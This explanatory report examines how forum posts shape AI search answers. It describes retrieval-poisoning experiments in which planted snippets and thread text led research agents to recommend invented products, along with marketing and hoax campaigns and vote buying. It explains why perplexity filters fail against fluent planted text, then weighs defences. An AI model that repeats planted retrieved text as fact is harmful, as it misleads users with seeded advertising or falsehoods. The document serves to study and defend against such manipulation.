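All of these conflicts can occur in one forum thread. Suppose four people give different battery lives for the same headphones. Two may own different versions, another may have posted before a software update, and the fourth may be wrong. If they also disagree about whether the headphones sound good, that is a matter of opinion. An assistant needs the version numbers and dates to tell these cases apart, and a snippet may leave them out. Cattan and colleagues found this problem with ordinary web pages. Snippets gave several dates for when Toyota "first came", but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events.

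These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also provides little evidence about false posts, because only five of its questions involved misinformation. The researchers suggest that misinformation is rare among Google's top ten results, but Google's ranking doesn't filter a thread's comments individually.

### What readers notice

Links should help readers decide how much to trust an answer, but many readers seem to respond to the links without checking whether they support the answer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous AI answers to their own questions. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

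For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used an AI model to check whether each citation supported its claim. Their preference model can be written as

log odds that a reader prefers answer A = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + b × (A's feature − B's feature)

where the feature might be the number of supporting citations and b shows how strongly it goes with preference. The weight was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead on the study's scale in either kind would correspond to winning about 57% of the votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

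People also slightly preferred answers that cited community sites (0.061) and slightly disliked those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The community category combines Reddit and Quora with blogs, Medium and Substack, and it excludes Stack Overflow, which is grouped with technology sites, so the first figure is only a rough measure of forums. Both results are also correlations. Readers may prefer answers with a Reddit link because they trust Reddit, or because Reddit leads to better answers for people who ask for recommendations.

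*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives stronger evidence about links, from an experiment in which 4,927 American adults saw AI search answers on policy and other public issues. Adding reference links increased trust equally whether the links were valid or invalid (broken or invented). People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results, but that didn't make them trust the invalid links less.

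The same experiment tested coloured highlighting that showed where the AI was more or less certain. Trust fell when the highlighting marked only uncertain passages. It also fell, but by less, when the highlighting showed high confidence as well. Companies that want users to trust their assistants therefore have a reason not to display uncertainty. Lower trust may still be good for users if they trusted the answers too much to begin with, but Li and Aral did not measure whether people's trust was justified.

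The researchers also added a line saying what percentage of users had found the answer helpful, with the number chosen at random. Readers trusted answers with high percentages more than those with low ones. Displaying a comment's vote score in an assistant's answer could similarly affect trust, even on questions where votes are a poor guide to the truth.

AI summaries can also distort how readers see the balance of opinion in a discussion. In *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), 144 people read simulated threads on political topics. Readers conformed more to the majority when they saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed than when they read only the comments. Written summaries made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were. Adding a count to a written summary may therefore replace a false impression of balance with undue influence from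 the majority, especially if many of the commenters copied the same source.

People may not notice these effects on themselves. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how 278 people reacted to Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews to the summaries, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries moved people's attitudes towards the view they presented, and did so more strongly at the top of the results page than in the middle.

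Summaries may also change the discussions that later answers draw on. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, but they took less part in the threads and their comments became more similar to the summaries. On a real forum, that similarity could add to the loop in which assistants retrieve echoes of their own earlier answers.

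## How easily can planted posts change an answer?

Planted text is text that people post to change what AI systems say, while presenting it as an ordinary contribution. Some of the forum posts that end up in assistants' answers are planted. The people who plant them include supplement sellers, marketing agencies, pranksters and Londoners who want shorter queues for sandwiches.

### Who gains

Sellers have the most obvious reason to plant posts, because someone who asks an assistant for a good sleep supplement may buy the one it names without opening the thread behind the answer. Marketing firms offer to get products into these threads, a service they call AI-engine optimization, or AEO. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) quotes one firm that promises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts". The business grew out of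 older efforts to rank well in Google. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* (2024) described one example, a service called ReplyGuy that plugged products in Reddit threads.

Votes can also be bought. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a website offering Reddit upvotes at two cents each and downvotes at one cent. A company could use them to promote real customers' praise or push down their complaints without writing any posts. Bought votes might well influence Reddit Answers, which strongly favours comments that outscore the rest of their thread, since a handful of votes can change the order in a thread with six replies.

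Novaknown estimates that lifting a planted post into the range that chatbots quote costs about 40 cents, the price of 20 upvotes. This estimate isn't based on a test in which someone bought votes and checked an assistant's answer.

Brigading is coordinated voting or posting by a group. Members may do it unpaid, out of loyalty to a product or a party, and may find it easier to push a comment down than up. In Glenski and Weninger's experiments on Reddit, a false downvote hurt comments far more than a false upvote helped them. Reddit Answers also rarely selects comments with a score of zero or less. A group could therefore downvote a warning to keep it out of the answer, even though it stays in the thread.

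In 2019, a Russian operation known as Secondary Infektion posted leaked papers on US-UK trade talks to Reddit. Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, used them in his election campaign. A similar post today could also reach voters through an AI assistant. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, warns that chatbots are already repeating falsehoods seeded by Russia, China and Iran, although forum posts are only one way these falsehoods could reach chatbots.

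Pranksters plant posts for amusement, and often to embarrass AI companies. They use much the same methods as the marketers. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) quotes Robbie Fordyce of Monash University as saying that whether people call this "poisoning" or "a brand campaign" depends on their point of view.

### Many questions, few threads

One planted post can affect the answers to many questions because different questions often lead an assistant to the same pages. Zhang and colleagues used 176 questions from 11 topics, and each topic contained many wordings of a few basic questions. One topic was how to leave Comcast, which sells internet service under the name Xfinity. People can ask about this in dozens of ways, and an agent will turn each version into different search queries. But the search engine keeps returning the same threads, because only a limited number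 discuss leaving Comcast.

The researchers measured this as

recurrence of a page = questions in the topic for which the agent retrieved the page / all questions in the topic

For OmniThink, the same YouTube video came up for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson. With each of the three open agents, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for more than one question. Gemini Deep Research made 19 citations to a single video about cancelling Xfinity. STORM and Co-STORM use the same search service and had 37 recurring pages in common, so one planted comment could reach users of both.

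Running more searches doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a thread has a 10% chance of appearing in any one search. If an agent runs nine independent searches, the chance that the thread appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^9 ≈ 61%

Real searches on one topic overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Still, an agent that searches more widely is more likely to find both good evidence and popular threads that somebody has tampered with.

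### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of planted text without posting anything. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and, if a page they had chosen appeared, added a sentence to the end of its snippet. If no search returned the page, the agent received ordinary results, so the researchers couldn't force their text into a report.

The researchers considered it unethical to put false recommendations on the live web, where people and search engines would find them. The simulation also recorded which runs had received the added sentence, which is hard to find out when the text is on a real website.

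The sentence was about 13 words long, roughly half the length of an ordinary snippet, and promoted something that didn't exist. For questions about dating apps for divorced men over 50, it recommended an app called SilverPath. For questions about Comcast, it said many customers used a service called CancelEase to cancel.

The researchers counted a run as exposed if the agent received the added text, and as a mention if the invented name appeared in the report. No report mentioned an invented name without exposure, so

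P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

With one altered page per topic, Co-STORM's agent received the sentence in 60.6% of runs and used the name in 50.6% of those, so the name appeared in about 30.7% of all reports.

Across all runs with one altered page, the three agents mentioned the invented name in 22–37% of reports. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 38–51% for reports citing the planted content, because that range counts only runs in which the agent was exposed to the content.

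| Agent | What the researchers altered | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | One snippet | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | One snippet | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | One snippet | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three snippets | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | Three snippets | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | Three snippets | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
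| Co-STORM | Three full threads | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | Three full threads | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | Three full threads | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The agents differ in how they choose text for the report. Co-STORM adds every snippet it receives to its notes, and it cited the altered page in every exposed run. STORM simulates a conversation between experts with different perspectives, who may leave out a given snippet. OmniThink keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of the report, which filters out some planted text along with other material.

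That filter may explain why planting more text didn't always work better. When the researchers altered every page that a search returned from a chosen subreddit or similar part of a site, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its overall mention rate was only 20.0%. For STORM, the same change raised the mention rate to 51.4%.

### When the agent reads the whole thread

In the full-thread test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of threads that were typically about 1,000 words long. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet the invented name appeared in 30% to 53% of exposed runs.

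Zhang and colleagues altered three threads, so three altered snippets are a fairer comparison than the single altered snippet they use. Compared with three altered snippets, full threads lowered the mention rate after exposure by 9 to 12 percentage points for every agent. Compared with one, they made no difference to Co-STORM. The planted text was also ten times as long in the full threads as in the snippets, which may have raised the mention rate, so reading whole threads could offer more protection than the table suggests.

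The reports' links didn't always help a reader trace the false claim. After reading altered threads, OmniThink generated praise for the tacos, enchiladas and salsas at Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant in Austin, but the links beside it went to the websites of two real restaurants, Suerte and Matt's El Rancho.

### Which topics were easiest

The topic mattered at least as much as the agent. These are the mention rates after exposure for five topics, with one altered snippet in each.

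| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Dating apps | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 30.0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Roomba or Dyson | 14.3% | 18.2% | No exposure |

Questions that ask for a list seem to be the easiest to influence, since a report on brunch places can always include one more. A user who asks whether to buy a Roomba or a Dyson has already named the candidates, which leaves less room for a third brand. These rates come from small samples, though, and Co-STORM's 88.9% for brunch is eight reports out of nine.

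None of the agents received the planted text on weight-loss supplements, because almost no user-generated page came up for more than one of those questions. Only OmniThink received the text on muscle-building supplements, and it didn't mention the invented product.

### A compound that doesn't exist

Those supplement questions were broad, and many health sites answer them. Reddit users also ask about specific substances with little research behind them, so Zhang and colleagues ran another test with 460 questions based on posts in communities such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides. The posters were deciding whether to take something or asking about other people's experiences.

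Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and its report named the nonexistent compound for 46 of those 99 (46.5%), or 10% of all questions. Exposure was much less common than in the main test, but Co-STORM was about as likely to use the text once it received it.

The researchers describe these as recommendations, though they counted any report that contained the name. In one example, the planted text read like a user's account of finding a real compound disappointing, switching to the invented one and noticing better energy and recovery. The report placed this after genuine statistics from a drug-review site and wrote that "some" users had switched, turning one invented account into a claim about several people.

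### What the simulation leaves out

These rates don't show how often a real planted comment would succeed. The researchers chose their target pages by watching which ones the same agents retrieved, but an outsider would have to guess which pages to target. They also guaranteed that the planted sentence appeared in the snippet. On the live web, the search engine selects the snippet text and might take it from a different comment.

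No moderator could remove the text either, and the researchers didn't have to wait for a search engine to index it. A fuller calculation for snippets would be

P(mention) = P(post survives until indexed) × P(page returned) × P(snippet includes the planted text) × P(model uses it)

The simulation assumes that moderators never remove a planted post in time and that the snippet always includes the planted sentence. If moderators removed half the planted posts in time and the snippet included the planted sentence one time in five, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 3%. Those two rates are made up, but they show how much the result depends on steps the experiment skipped.

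The overall rates also seem to leave out some questions. Co-STORM's percentages in the one-snippet test correspond to 39 mentions in 127 runs, but the full set had 176 questions. The missing questions probably include those on supplements. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to about 22%.

Other test choices made the planted text less likely to change an answer. It always came last, had no upvotes, and in most tests appeared on at most three pages. A determined company could get its text placed earlier, upvoted, and posted on more pages.

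Moderators may also miss planted posts. Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debate community, often with invented life stories. According to Novaknown, the people who argued with these accounts didn't notice they were AI, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

The largest uncertainty is how easily planted posts would change answers from the systems people actually use. The open agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and dated model, and the researchers couldn't intercept the searches of OpenAI's or Google's agents. Gemini Deep Research looks more exposed than OpenAI Deep Research because it repeatedly cites the same user-generated pages, while OpenAI's agent cites hardly any. But a stronger model might ignore the planted text even after retrieving it. Testing this would require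 putting false material on the live web.

### Planted text in commercial assistants

Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, tested how planted posts affect AI answers for Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. The test began with a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights, and 56 questions, many of which assumed things that had never happened. After a first round with eight AI products, Makosiewicz added an official FAQ to the site and planted three false accounts elsewhere: a blog post, a Reddit question-and-answer thread by a supposed insider, and an article on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. The accounts contradicted one another and the FAQ.

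In the second round, Perplexity and Grok repeated the false stories as fact. Gemini and Google's AI Mode had often doubted that the company existed, but now described its founder and its workshop in Portland. Gemini and Perplexity included planted misinformation in 37% to 39% of their answers, or about 21 of the 56. The two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7% and cited the FAQ in 84%. Claude never found any of the pages, so it kept answering that the company didn't exist.

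This is good evidence that planted pages could change the answers of several commercial products in late 2025, but weaker evidence about Reddit's influence. The Medium article had the largest effect, apparently because it debunked some of the other lies before adding new ones. It also repeated a version of the Reddit thread's story about a pricing error, so that story could have reached an answer from either page. Isolating Reddit's influence would have required a test with only the thread planted.

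Search Engine Journal objected that the planted pages supplied names, places and numbers while the official site offered no specifics. The FAQ, for example, said the company didn't publish unit counts. An assistant asked about production figures will naturally use the only page that has one. A real company would usually have customers, press coverage and older pages to compare the figure with. Ahrefs also sells tools for monitoring what AI systems say about brands, so it benefits if companies worry about what those systems say about them.

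A hoax about the video game *Grand Theft Auto 6* relied much more on Reddit. Between July and September 2025, the YouTuber Jeffery Phillips posted across several subreddits and other social networks that the game would have a button to make characters twerk. GamesRadar's *Google's terrible AI Overview thought GTA 6 has a twerk button* treats the hoax as a success.

The overview was less definite than that headline. According to the Daily Dot, it cited Phillips' comment, but with the caveat that the Reddit posts "seem to be based on player speculation". The planted comment therefore changed what the overview discussed and which sources it linked to, but not its conclusion, which was reasonable. The Cornell experiment would still have counted this answer as a success, because it counted any mention.

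In June 2026, an AI answer in DuckDuckGo's search engine stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community with about 45,000 subscribers where users post absurd falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the answer drew on Reddit. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) lists the answer's sources as an article on a news site called WKNA49, which had presented the joke as real, and an unrelated ABC News report.

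If that record is right, the joke reached the answer through a page that looked like news. A search tool that excluded every forum would still have found that page, and a model that gives news sites more weight than Reddit users would have been more likely to treat the joke as fact. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said the feature had been "deliberately tricked".

Text planted outside a forum can also change an answer. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, wrote a page on his personal site that declared him a champion hot-dog eater among tech journalists. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim, while Claude did not. By February 25, a reader of that blog found that Grok was describing the page as deliberately fake, presumably because coverage of the hoax had reached the web. Smithsonian magazine's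 *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* similarly reports that chatbots described an invented condition as real.

### Campaigns that may not have reached an assistant

The best-known Reddit hoax aimed at AI fooled a website rather than an assistant. In July 2023, *World of Warcraft* players wrote excitedly on the game's subreddit about "Glorbo", a feature that didn't exist. Z League, a gaming site that seemed to publish AI-written articles with almost no supervision, reported their reactions as news under the headline "World of Warcraft Players Excited For Glorbo's Introduction". TheWrap's *Reddit Baits AI-Driven Website Into Posting Fake News* points out that the original Reddit post had openly said it was meant to bait an AI bot. Schneier on Security's *Fooling an AI Article Writer* (2023) notes that the site later took the article down.

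In October 2024, Londoners tried to mislead tourists by praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain that locals regard as a tourist trap. The campaign began after a user complained on r/london that influencers had ruined a sandwich shop in Borough Market. At least five more threads followed within days, according to Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google’s AI to Keep Tourists Out*, and one commenter hoped that AI would learn from the "ringing endorsement". A mock-solemn notice on one thread said that it would stay up despite reports of spam, because it broke no rules.

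Coffey (2024), in *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can't sleepwalk into a world*, celebrated the posters for fooling Google but gave no example of an AI answer that had changed. Android Authority's *Redditors game Google AI to keep favorite food spots influencer-free* (2024) said the effect remained to be seen. Even if an assistant had later recommended Angus Steakhouse, it would have been hard to attribute this to the campaign, because the chain has several branches in the busiest parts of London and many ordinary travel pages presumably mention it.

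Commercial campaigns are harder to spot because nobody announces them. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, said that companies were using the community for answer engine optimization (AEO). They banned new standalone posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides. Peptides are a broad group of compounds that includes approved drugs, such as insulin, and others that have had no human trials. Members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads, according to PPC Land.

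The moderators described two kinds of promotion. Some accounts recommend a product in the comments, which one moderator considered normal word of mouth. The moderators worried more about agencies that post a vague, popular question, wait for real members to fill the thread with opinions, and then work brand names into the discussion. The genuine replies make such a thread look trustworthy to a search engine, a model or a person.

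A moderator also sent 404 Media a suspected example. Someone had asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. Once the thread had comments, the poster added a link to the app, saying people kept asking about it. The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the replies.

Zhang and colleagues describe the crackdown as a response to attacks that communities noticed after a draft of their paper became public. But 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported the ban on June 3, before the outlet covered the Cornell research, and the moderators' statement blamed the companies' posts and a surge of interest in peptides. The moderators' account is good evidence that companies are trying to influence AI answers. However, it gives no example of an answer that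 changed as a result, and the moderators can't see what ChatGPT retrieves from their community.

Reddit replied that it has removed manipulated content for two decades, using both human reviewers and automated tools. A spokesperson also told 404 Media that AEO can backfire when users notice that a post isn't authentic. That is reasonable for readers of the thread, who can downvote the post or complain about it, but people who see only the assistant's answer can't do either. The moderators admitted that even they now rely mostly on recognising patterns, and they worried about punishing members who had simply found a product they liked.

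## What lowers the risk while keeping what forums are good for?

The moderators' worry about punishing genuine members applies to AI companies too. A search tool that drops forum pages, or a filter that removes anything resembling an advertisement, also discards honest recommendations. To judge such a measure, researchers need to know how much false material and how much useful material it removes.

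### Leaving forums out

The simplest defence is to stop the assistant from using forum sites. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking eight sites with user-generated content in Co-STORM's search tool. They ran all 176 questions with and without the block.

| Average per question | Sites allowed | Sites blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| User-generated pages among them | 2.1 | 0 |
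| Entries in the agent's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality rating, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Variety of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so it wrote its reports from less evidence. A developer could have it fetch the next search results, but the researchers didn't test that.

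The quality rating fell by 0.04 points, or 1% of the range of scores. Zhang and colleagues think this understates the loss. A small AI model gave the ratings, and they mostly reflect how well the agent's own model writes up whatever it receives. The variety score compares the meaning of the sources, so it may miss the difference between a manual and a customer's account of using the product.

That is plausible, but the drop could also be small because forum pages added little to these reports. The test can't show which explanation is right, and the claim in the paper's abstract that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports" is too strong.

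The rating also doesn't measure truth. It combines scores for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, so a report that recommended Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant in Austin, could score as well as an accurate one, and might score slightly higher for novelty. To find out whether blocking makes answers more truthful, someone would have to check the claims in both sets of reports.

A fixed list of forums also misses other sites that anyone can write on and ordinary sites that someone has hacked. Marketers can also move to sites that aren't on the list. After Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell in August 2026, Steve Rubel of the communications firm Burson told Axios that brands should be "engaged on many different channels".

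Companies can instead block forums only on topics where bad advice is dangerous, or decline to answer questions on those topics. Google limited user-generated content after the glue incident in 2024. It also said that year that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news and had tightened the rules for health. This fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which an assistant could tolerate far more wrong posts about a café's closure than about tax. But many questions don't fit one topic. Someone who asks whether dizziness is normal in the first week on a drug needs the official list of side effects, and may also want to hear from people who have taken it.

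Users should be able to find out which rule a company has chosen. Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue in *Invisible Source Skew* that AI companies can change which sources shape an answer without users being able to see or contest the change. Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations began to fall on August 8, the day ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into searches, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that was the cause. After the earlier drop in September 2025, one popular explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. The marketing firm Semrush doubted that this explained the whole drop.

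The sources that replace a forum may also be less reliable than they look. Klonick and DiResta describe Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that had apparently not updated an article between April 24 and late August 2026. By one estimate, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times. An assistant that replaced a busy forum with such a site would sound more authoritative but lose the forum users who notice when something has changed.

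### Filtering the text

A finer approach is to keep forum pages but remove suspicious passages. One common detector measures perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds the wording. For a passage of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(word | the words before it))

The score is low for ordinary phrases and high for gibberish. This scoring worked against older attacks in which software searched for any string of words that would fool a retrieval system, because those strings were often gibberish.

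A filter that removed the oddest text would discard real users' slang and typing errors while keeping planted advertisements. Zhang and colleagues found that planted text was more fluent than real comments when they compared 300 genuine snippets with 300 of matched length that included planted text. With GPT-2, an old language model, the genuine snippets averaged 3.51 and those with planted text 3.29, where a lower score means more predictable wording. Two related detectors gave the same pattern.

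Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a cut-off low enough to remove half the planted snippets would also remove about 31% of the genuine ones. Marketers could then get around it by adding a few spelling mistakes.

Another option is to ask a language model whether each passage looks like manipulation. This takes one extra call to the model per passage.

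| Agent | Extra calls per question, user-generated pages only | Extra calls per question, every page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STORM | 5.3 | 28.4 |
| Co-STORM | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| OmniThink | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Increase over normal use | 7–11% | 33–61% |

The 7–11% increase that Zhang and colleagues estimated for the check seems acceptable for a report that already takes dozens of calls. But they didn't report how much planted text the check would catch, which matters more.

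False alarms could be a serious problem because most posts are probably genuine. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 forum passages are planted, and that a checker catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would remove 9 planted passages and about 50 genuine ones. Many of those 50 would presumably be from customers who liked a product and named it, and someone choosing a vacuum cleaner wants to read those posts.

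A small model trained for this one job would cost less per passage. But Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine posts to train it on, and marketers would keep changing their methods. For now, it may be safer to respond to a suspicious score by looking for a second source than by deleting the post.

### Giving repetition less weight

Even a perfect filter for planted text would leave in sincere mistakes and copied answers, so the model also has to give less weight to unreliable text. Schuster and colleagues found that a social media user's claim, if repeated, could outweigh a government source, and that a warning in the prompt only partly fixed this. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to resist the effect of repetition.

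They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a "teacher" and trained another as a "student". For each of 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables, the teacher saw each table once. The student saw the same pair in two versions, one of which repeated a table. Its task was to give the teacher's answer probabilities both times. The training minimized

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

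where D is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose that the teacher gives the registry's date a 65% chance. If seeing the other date twice pulls the student down to 30%, D is about 0.26. If the student stays at 60%, D is only about 0.005. The second term therefore teaches the student to answer as if nobody had repeated anything, while the first discourages it from changing its other preferences.

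The researchers trained the model on newspapers and named people, then tested it on government sources and social media users. They also prompted it to consider credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

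In the first conflict, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government. In the second, the effect fell by 78.3%, but the preference for government became more than two and a half times as strong, perhaps because of the added prompt.

This training may also make the model discount real agreement. After training, its response when two users posted the same table separately was closer to its response when a single table named both users. In that single table, the second user had made little difference to the models' responses. In the earlier calculation, a second independent witness greatly weakened the case for the registry, so a model that barely reacts to a second witness would be too confident in the registry.

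The prompt against "simple repetition" was less effective but more selective. In the Qwen models, it reduced the influence of one user's repeated table more than it reduced the influence of two users who agreed.

How much agreement should count depends on whether people made their observations separately. When statisticians average n reports whose errors are equally correlated, they treat them as worth

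n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent reports, where r is the correlation. If ten people report a printer fault and r is 0.1, their posts are worth about five independent reports. If r is 0.9, because nearly all of them are repeating one post, they are worth about 1.1.

An assistant can't measure r directly, but it can look for clues. Different printer models, error codes and photographs suggest that people saw the fault themselves. Identical phrases or links to the same article suggest copying. Schuster and colleagues warn against removing duplicates without considering their source.

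They also don't know whether the training would work outside their invented tables and forced choices. Even if it did, the model would keep whatever ranking of sources it started with. They point out that no ranking suits every context, since lobbyists can capture an institution and an individual's account is sometimes more accurate than the official one.

### Checking the finished answer

The system can also check its answer before the user sees it. To test whether manipulated reports stand out, Zhang and colleagues compared each one with a clean report on the same question. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80.

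That comparison may make manipulation look harder to spot than it is, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a better baseline. Manipulation is probably still hard to spot, because the planted text changes one recommendation and the agent writes it up in the same style as the rest of the report. A live system also has no clean copy for comparison.

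Looking for outside confirmation seems more promising. If a report recommends a restaurant, the system can search for its address, menu and map listing. That should catch Sol Azteca, but not invented praise for a real restaurant.

Google uses the word "corroboration" for a weaker check, which is linking an answer to pages that support it. According to documentation that Google published in November, the model first writes the answer from snippets of search results, then adds these links (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*). The glue answer could have passed this check, because a page did support it. A stricter rule would require a second source that hadn't taken the claim from the first.

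Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* also gives site owners steps to take if Google misattributes their content, but these steps can help only after the answer has appeared.

### Showing what kind of evidence it is

If an answer relies on a forum, the reader should be able to tell. In May 2026, Google announced that its AI answers would include previews of forum and social media posts. Google adds context such as the creator's name or handle, or the name of the community (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). Someone asking how to photograph the northern lights might see quotations about exposure time from a photography forum, with a link to the discussion. Google also placed more links beside the text they support.

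Quoting a post can keep the "I" and "in my case" that rewriting tends to remove, and naming the community shows who the advice comes from, such as hobby photographers. But Google's announcement doesn't mention showing the post's date or whether other users disagreed. For a question about software, the date may be more useful than the username.

The heading above forum content could also mislead readers. Google uses "Expert Advice" on some searches and "Community Perspectives" on others, according to MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026). Çelebi notes in *Google expands AI Overviews with forum and community insights* (2026) that Google's criteria for expertise are unclear. "Community Perspectives" is the safer heading unless someone has checked the poster's qualifications, as r/AskDocs moderators do for doctors.

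In October, Google moved links higher in more of its AI answers and expanded the displays that highlight a user's preferred sources (Southern, 2026, *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*). These changes make answers easier to check, but they may also make people who don't check more trusting, since in Li and Aral's experiment even broken links increased trust.

Google's published evidence is about clicks. Budaraju reports that in early tests people were significantly more likely to click links labelled as their own news subscriptions. This shows that labels change behaviour, but not that they make readers' beliefs more accurate. A better test would show people the same answer with and without labels, ask how likely they think each claim is to be true, and compare their estimates with the facts.

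Google had already tried a separate, clearly named place for health experiences, "What People Suggest", which launched on phones in the United States in March 2025. According to TechSpot, it used AI to collect discussions from sites such as Reddit, Quora and X. Someone with arthritis could use it to see how others with the condition exercised. Google said at the time that it would organize people's perspectives into "easy-to-understand themes", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Removes "What People Suggest" Health SERP Feature* (2026).

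A year later, Google had dropped the feature. KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers* summarizes *The Guardian*'s report of March 16, 2026, which drew on three people familiar with the decision. Google told reporters that the removal was part of a "broader simplification" and had nothing to do with safety or quality, so it is weak evidence that the design failed. Keeping patients' experiences apart from medical facts was sensible, although sorting comments into themes can still hide how many people each theme represents. Seven weeks after the report, Google announced its forum previews for a much wider range of searches.

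A useful label for a forum claim can be one sentence, such as "Two users reported this in March 2025, before the current version, and a third said it didn't work." Labels make answers longer and may lower trust, so the assistant shouldn't add them to settled facts.

### What Reddit removes

Platforms can remove fake posts and votes before assistants retrieve them. In July 2026, Reddit said that its automated systems were catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, preventing 23 million views of spam, and revoking nearly two million fake votes. These are the company's own figures, and PPC Land notes that Reddit's post doesn't describe the systems behind them in detail.

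Reddit also claimed a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam, but news outlets disagree about the baseline. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* says the figure compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months. Social Media Today and Global Dating Insights describe it as a fall from the year before.

Even if the figures are accurate, they cover only what Reddit caught. Two million revoked votes could be nearly all the fake votes on the site or a small fraction of them. Reddit could let independent researchers buy votes for harmless test posts and publish the share that survived. The researchers could also measure how long each removal took, since a fake vote that lasts a day may already have changed which comments people and assistants see.

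Reddit checks for suspicious signals when someone creates an account, and later uses language models to find coordinated behaviour. It also labels permitted bots with an "[App]" tag. As Novaknown points out, Reddit asks for proof that a person is behind an account only if it already suspects automation. Checking everyone would catch more bots, but it might drive away people who discuss an illness or a bad employer under a pseudonym. It also wouldn't stop companies from paying people to praise their products.

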